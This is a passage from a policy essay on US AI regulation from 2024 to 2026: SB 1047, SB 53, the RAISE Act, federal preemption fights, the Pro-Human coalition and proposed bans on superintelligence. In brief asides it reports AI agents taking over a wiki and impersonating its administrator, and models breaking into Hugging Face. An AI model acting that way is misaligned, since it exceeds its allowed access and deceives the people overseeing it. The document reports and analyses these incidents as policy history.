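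Presenting catastrophic-risk work as security probably helped it survive in the United States, where a new administration was hostile to "safety". The evidence that it helped in Britain is weaker, because the government gave no sign that it would otherwise have closed the institute. Removing bias from the remit does not in itself improve the detection of biological weapons. The conflict was over remit, staff and political favour, and a government could resolve it by funding a separate team on discrimination and giving it the same access to models.

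### Pauses and bans

Some people on the catastrophic-risk side think testing and licences are not enough. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view at MIRI that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction, and that only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent this. ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would prohibit it.

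A near-term campaigner could support such a ban without expecting extinction. Lazar and Pascal ask in *AGI and Democracy* whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, and argue that the public may lose its chance to decide if it waits. Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling AI agents "rogue" hides other important issues, but still takes their behavior seriously. In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share work on their tasks and impersonated its administrator. The company seems to have known for months without disclosing it. A campaigner could want companies to slow down because they conceal such incidents.

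How much the near-term agenda would lose depends on how broad the ban is. A ban on superintelligence alone would not take away anything people use today. A pause on training any more capable model would delay better medical tools and translation for neglected languages, along with any job losses those models would cause. Neither policy would help people rejected by biased hiring programs, because employers already have those programs. A pause might temporarily increase present harms if companies moved engineers from research to selling existing models more widely, but it would also give regulators time to study a model before its successor replaced it.

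A pause would serve the catastrophic-risk agenda by giving researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems, but a pause in only one country could backfire. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. An international pause would probably need the kind of chip checks that Marsh proposed, so it would also revive the dispute over surveillance.

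Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. According to White, Amodei now wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI improving itself, so that people stay involved in its development. Such a limit would leave hospitals, translators and small firms free to use existing models, and it would set back the near-term agenda much less than a general pause would. A near-term campaigner who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could still object to a broad pause because it would delay benefits, and extra staff or money would not remove that objection.

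## State laws and the coalition against preemption, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 several states had binding laws on frontier models, while speed limits, licences and bans on such models were still proposals. The same legislatures were passing laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, so campaigners from both agendas were lobbying the same legislators. When Stix and Maas argued for joint work in 2021, they had to rely on three cases from other fields. Since then there have been state campaigns on AI itself, some joint and some separate, and their results can be compared.

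### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

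The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the economic justice group Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Some organisations with no history of worrying about superintelligence also supported it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom.

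OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would damage open models and university research. Representative Zoe Lofgren made the distraction argument, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Two years later, she helped found the House caucus on AI safety. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

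The bill passed both chambers easily, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. The first objection would justify a broader law at least as well as a veto. The second follows the logic of the EU's original proposal and leaves the same gap for catastrophic risk. Newsom may also have been responding to an industry that is very important to California.

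### Two milder laws, and New York

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and must remind users they know to be children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. A family harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue, but only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers.

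SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk and gave its near-term supporters little directly, so it is not evidence that the two agendas do better with a bill each than with one ambitious bill. The bills of 2025 differed from it more in how much they demanded than in whether they combined the agendas. SB 53, for example, does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or require an outside audit.

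The bills on children fit this explanation too. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, the stricter bill, and withdrawn its support from SB 243 after late amendments weakened it. On each agenda, then, the governor rejected a demanding bill and accepted a milder one. Four bills and one governor are limited evidence, but the strictness of the bills explains these results better than a separation between the two agendas does.

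In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90 percent and brought most of the law into line with SB 53.

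| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
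| Maximum fine | A percentage of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Several other things had changed by 2025. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a group of experts, including Li, and in June 2025 they recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Anthropic endorsed it, and companies that had signed the EU's code that summer were already promising to do much of what the bill required. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order, so California could no longer leave the matter to Washington. The push for SB 243 came instead from publicity around children's deaths and the lawsuits that followed. These changes could explain both bills without any cooperation between the two agendas, and there is little sign that the campaigns for SB 53 and SB 243 worked together.

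SB 53's milder terms limit which incidents companies must report. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The ten-year moratorium

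Federal preemption would have put all these laws at risk. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into a tax and spending bill of more than a thousand pages. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

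Opposition to preemption was very broad because there was no federal AI law to replace the state laws, so every group with a state law to defend would have lost it and got nothing in return.

| Opponents | What they stood to lose | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Power to enforce their own laws | 40 of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May 2025 |
| State legislators and governors | Power to make new laws | 260 legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters in June |
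| Child-safety groups | Laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes | Lobbied senators and rejected a compromise |
| Unions and artists | Rules on automated management and on copying voices and faces | The AFL-CIO, the Teamsters and SAG-AFTRA opposed it publicly |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of them yet law | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and others lobbied and organised |

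In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected. Her state is home to much of the country's music business, and in 2024 it had passed a law against AI copies of people's voices. On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and conservative activists said this limit would make the exemptions nearly worthless, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

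Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because senators who supported the moratorium had no reason to keep backing it once it was sure to lose. The Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so four Republican votes would have been enough to defeat it. Republican leaders also had to avoid a dispute within the party, since the whole bill passed later that day only because the vice president broke a tie. Judging whether the coalition mattered would require knowing which groups persuaded those four or so Republicans.

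Child-safety groups, musicians and Republican governors are the most likely to have defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn had spent years on bills about children and artists, and other Republicans objected to the federal government overruling the states. Extinction rarely came up in the public debate. Catastrophic-risk groups probably contributed staff, money and a reason for Democrats to stay interested, but the moratorium might well have failed without their help.

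The collapse of the compromise is the best evidence that the breadth of the coalition mattered. Cruz had offered the two groups closest to Blackburn an exception, and they could have accepted it and left the rest of the coalition without one. But they thought the offer was bad, so their refusal does not show that they would have turned down a good one for the sake of their allies.

### Preemption by order

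In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again, circulating language against state enforcement for inclusion in the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Thirty-six attorneys general wrote in protest, and the language stayed out of the bill. This failure is weaker evidence of the coalition's influence than the first, because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and few Democrats would have supported the language.

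On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right that the order did not cancel any; it could only make them more expensive to keep, through lawsuits and lost grants. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, and by June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

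The White House followed the order with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It combined broad preemption with reliance on existing agencies, which Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls a "light-touch" approach. The administration asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, a deadline the law firm Proskauer called ambitious. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

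This pressure had its clearest effect in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024, among the strictest American laws on algorithmic bias, required companies to take reasonable care that software used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

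The lawsuits may not be the only reason the law gave way, because Colorado's politicians had been uneasy about it from the start and had already delayed it. But the broad coalition that stopped Congress from overriding every state at once was much less help to one state defending one law. It also matters that the law addressed bias, which was the original subject of the near-term agenda and had less support on the right than child safety or musicians' rights.

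### Offers to part of the coalition

After 2025, anyone drafting a federal law to preempt state laws had to offer something in return. This creates a bargaining problem for the coalition, because its members agree that states should stay free to regulate but each cares mostly about the laws on its own issues. A drafter can offer one group the federal law it wants in a bill that overrides state laws another group needs.

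Such an offer can succeed even if it is worth less than what the group gives up. Suppose that a child-safety group values its state laws at 5, and a senator offers federal protections worth 4 (the numbers are invented). If the coalition is sure to hold, the group should refuse and keep the 5. But suppose there is a probability *p* that some other group will accept an offer first, and that the bill will then pass with nothing in it for children:

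value of refusing = 5 × (1 − *p*)

Once *p* exceeds 20 percent, refusing is worth less than 4, and the group should take the offer. Its allies can make the same calculation about the group. A coalition whose members distrust each other can therefore give up its state laws in exchange for something worth less, even if every member acts sensibly.

Blackburn made the most open attempt to assemble such a deal. She had objected to limiting the states without a federal law, as Roll Call (2026) recalls, and on 18 March 2026 she published a draft of one, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) organises the offers under the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities:

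- For children, the draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act and rules for companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press adds that it requires age checks and forbids minors to use AI companions.
- For artists and writers, it provides that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, and makes people liable for distributing unauthorised copies of a voice or face.
- For conservatives, it requires outside audits for discrimination based on political affiliation.
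- Under "communities", it has companies report job losses caused by AI, and sets up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced systems and collect data on dangers such as loss of control.

In exchange, the country would get "one federal rulebook". The summary does not specify which state laws would be preempted, so each group could hope that its own would survive.

The offers won endorsements. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists the bereaved parents of ParentsSOS, the Authors Guild and the recording industry. It also lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all work on the dangers of advanced AI. None of those three mentioned preemption in its statement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, committed himself to very little, calling parts of the draft "a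 strong starting point".

The supporters Blackburn named include no union and no group that works mainly on racial or gender bias. Mike Davis, a conservative activist who had fought the 2025 moratorium, welcomed the draft as a way to end state "algorithmic discrimination" mandates. He changed sides on preemption because the terms had changed, as one would expect from the bargaining problem. The deal left out the interests of people who wanted laws like Colorado's.

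The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, mainly offered concessions to the catastrophic-risk side. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks that also covered models used only internally, and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office confirmed that these included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Writers and musicians use the summaries to find out whether a company has trained on their work. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

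This time the catastrophic-risk groups refused to support the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Although the bill was written largely for Steinhauser's own cause, and he praised its attention to loss of control, he defended his allies' state laws, objecting that they already did far more on "child safety and consumer protections".

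Solidarity is probably only part of the explanation. These groups would also have lost SB 53 and the RAISE Act under the draft, and Steinhauser thought its safety rules fell short anyway. The groups may have expected to get better terms by waiting, and if so they were right. Opposition also came from the right. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

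In July, the sponsors used the FRONTIER Act to narrow the set of state laws that would be given up for a federal one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill was meant to override, and says that laws protecting minors would stay. The catastrophic-risk side would have given up only its own state laws to get its federal law. That is fairer to its allies, but it also gives them less reason to fight preemption, because a child-safety group whose laws are safe has no stake of its own in whether New York can require incident reports within 72 hours.

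| Proposal | What it offered | State laws at stake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Exceptions for some laws on children and artists | Most other AI laws, for five years | Collapsed within about a day |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Federal rules for children, artists and advanced AI | Unclear from the summary | Endorsed by groups in all three areas |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Federal duties on frontier developers | All laws on AI development, for three years | Catastrophic-risk groups campaigned against the preemption |
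| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stronger duties on frontier developers | Frontier-safety laws only | Sponsor dropped the override of stronger laws in November |

In November Trahan moved to "floor preemption", in which federal rules are a minimum and more protective state laws stand. That largely removes the bargaining problem, because no group has to give up a stronger law to get a federal one. But somebody still has to decide which law is more protective. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal rule does but define an incident more narrowly, and a company would have a strong incentive to argue that the state law is weaker.

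A federal floor would also fail to give industry and the White House what they wanted from a federal law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House had been "skeptical" of strict requirements even when the June draft offered three years of preemption. After the Democrats won the House in November, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, noted that any bill would still have to survive Trump's veto and hoped this would lead to lighter regulation. It could equally lead to no law. At the start of December 2026, Congress had neither preempted state laws nor passed anything to replace them.

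### The Pro-Human platform

Groups can oppose a moratorium together without agreeing on much else, since each can defend a different law. Some of the same groups have also tried to agree on what they support. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), about 90 people met secretly in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, none of them knowing beforehand who else was coming. They included church leaders, union representatives, people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and Trump supporters. On 4 March the coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles.

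The Future of Life Institute was behind the coalition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains why catastrophic-risk groups were looking for such allies. For a decade their donors had paid to persuade elite institutions, but research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, after lost jobs and damage to relationships. In the coalition's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, however, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, only slightly fewer than the 73 percent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. These findings are compatible, because people can support a ban when a pollster suggests one without otherwise thinking about the subject. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute planned to spend up to $8 million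 on advertising in five states to get people to think about it more.

The declaration is an incompletely theorized agreement on a larger scale than Stix and Maas imagined. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Yoshua Bengio, who fears loss of control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. So did Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford, and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death. The preamble does give a shared reason, that AI should serve humanity, but hardly anyone disagrees with it.

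Stix and Maas warned against agreeing on phrases that hide disagreement, and the 33 principles vary widely in how well they avoid this. Some are close to policies, such as those saying that powerful systems must have an off switch, that chatbots must be tested before release for whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and that executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The declaration would also prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. Others, such as "AI must not curtail individual liberty", are too vague to guide a legislator's vote. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted beside its name that the provisions on liability still needed elaboration.

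None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, words that a coalition stretching from Public Citizen to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck would probably have found hard to agree on. Nor do the principles mention preemption, the one issue on which this part of American politics had beaten the industry. The declaration does oppose exempting AI companies from "regulatory oversight", but a federal law could replace every state law without creating such an exemption. Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI could therefore sign the declaration in March and appear among the supporters of Blackburn's single rulebook in April without contradicting themselves.

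The platform has had mixed results in the states. Humans First, another signatory, lobbied for Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted the bill, and the state senate passed it. But the House speaker, who controlled the agenda, refused to give it a vote, even after a group from Humans First went to his office to demand one, as Spitfire News reports.

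On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought the coalition to Washington for an all-day Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders and Bannon both spoke. It attracted actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was to join them. The aim was to make Congress move faster. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had just said that companies should be responsible for policing safety, and that hasty regulation would lose the race to China.

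China also divided the speakers. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of chips. Curi (2026) observes in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. Stix and Maas expected this brittleness. People who want to slow AI down because it might escape everyone's control can regard China as a partner, but people who want to slow it down because they distrust powerful elites, including foreign ones, may not.

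Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar published their bill to ban superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI had signed a declaration calling for a prohibition, and Steinhauser had also signed it personally. He said that the two sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill goes further than the principle he signed. Its ban is permanent, it covers systems that show early signs of superintelligence, and it pauses other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules. Earlier that month, Steinhauser had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. That puts him closer to Sanders than to Bannon on China, though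 he is no closer to one than the other on what Congress should do at home.
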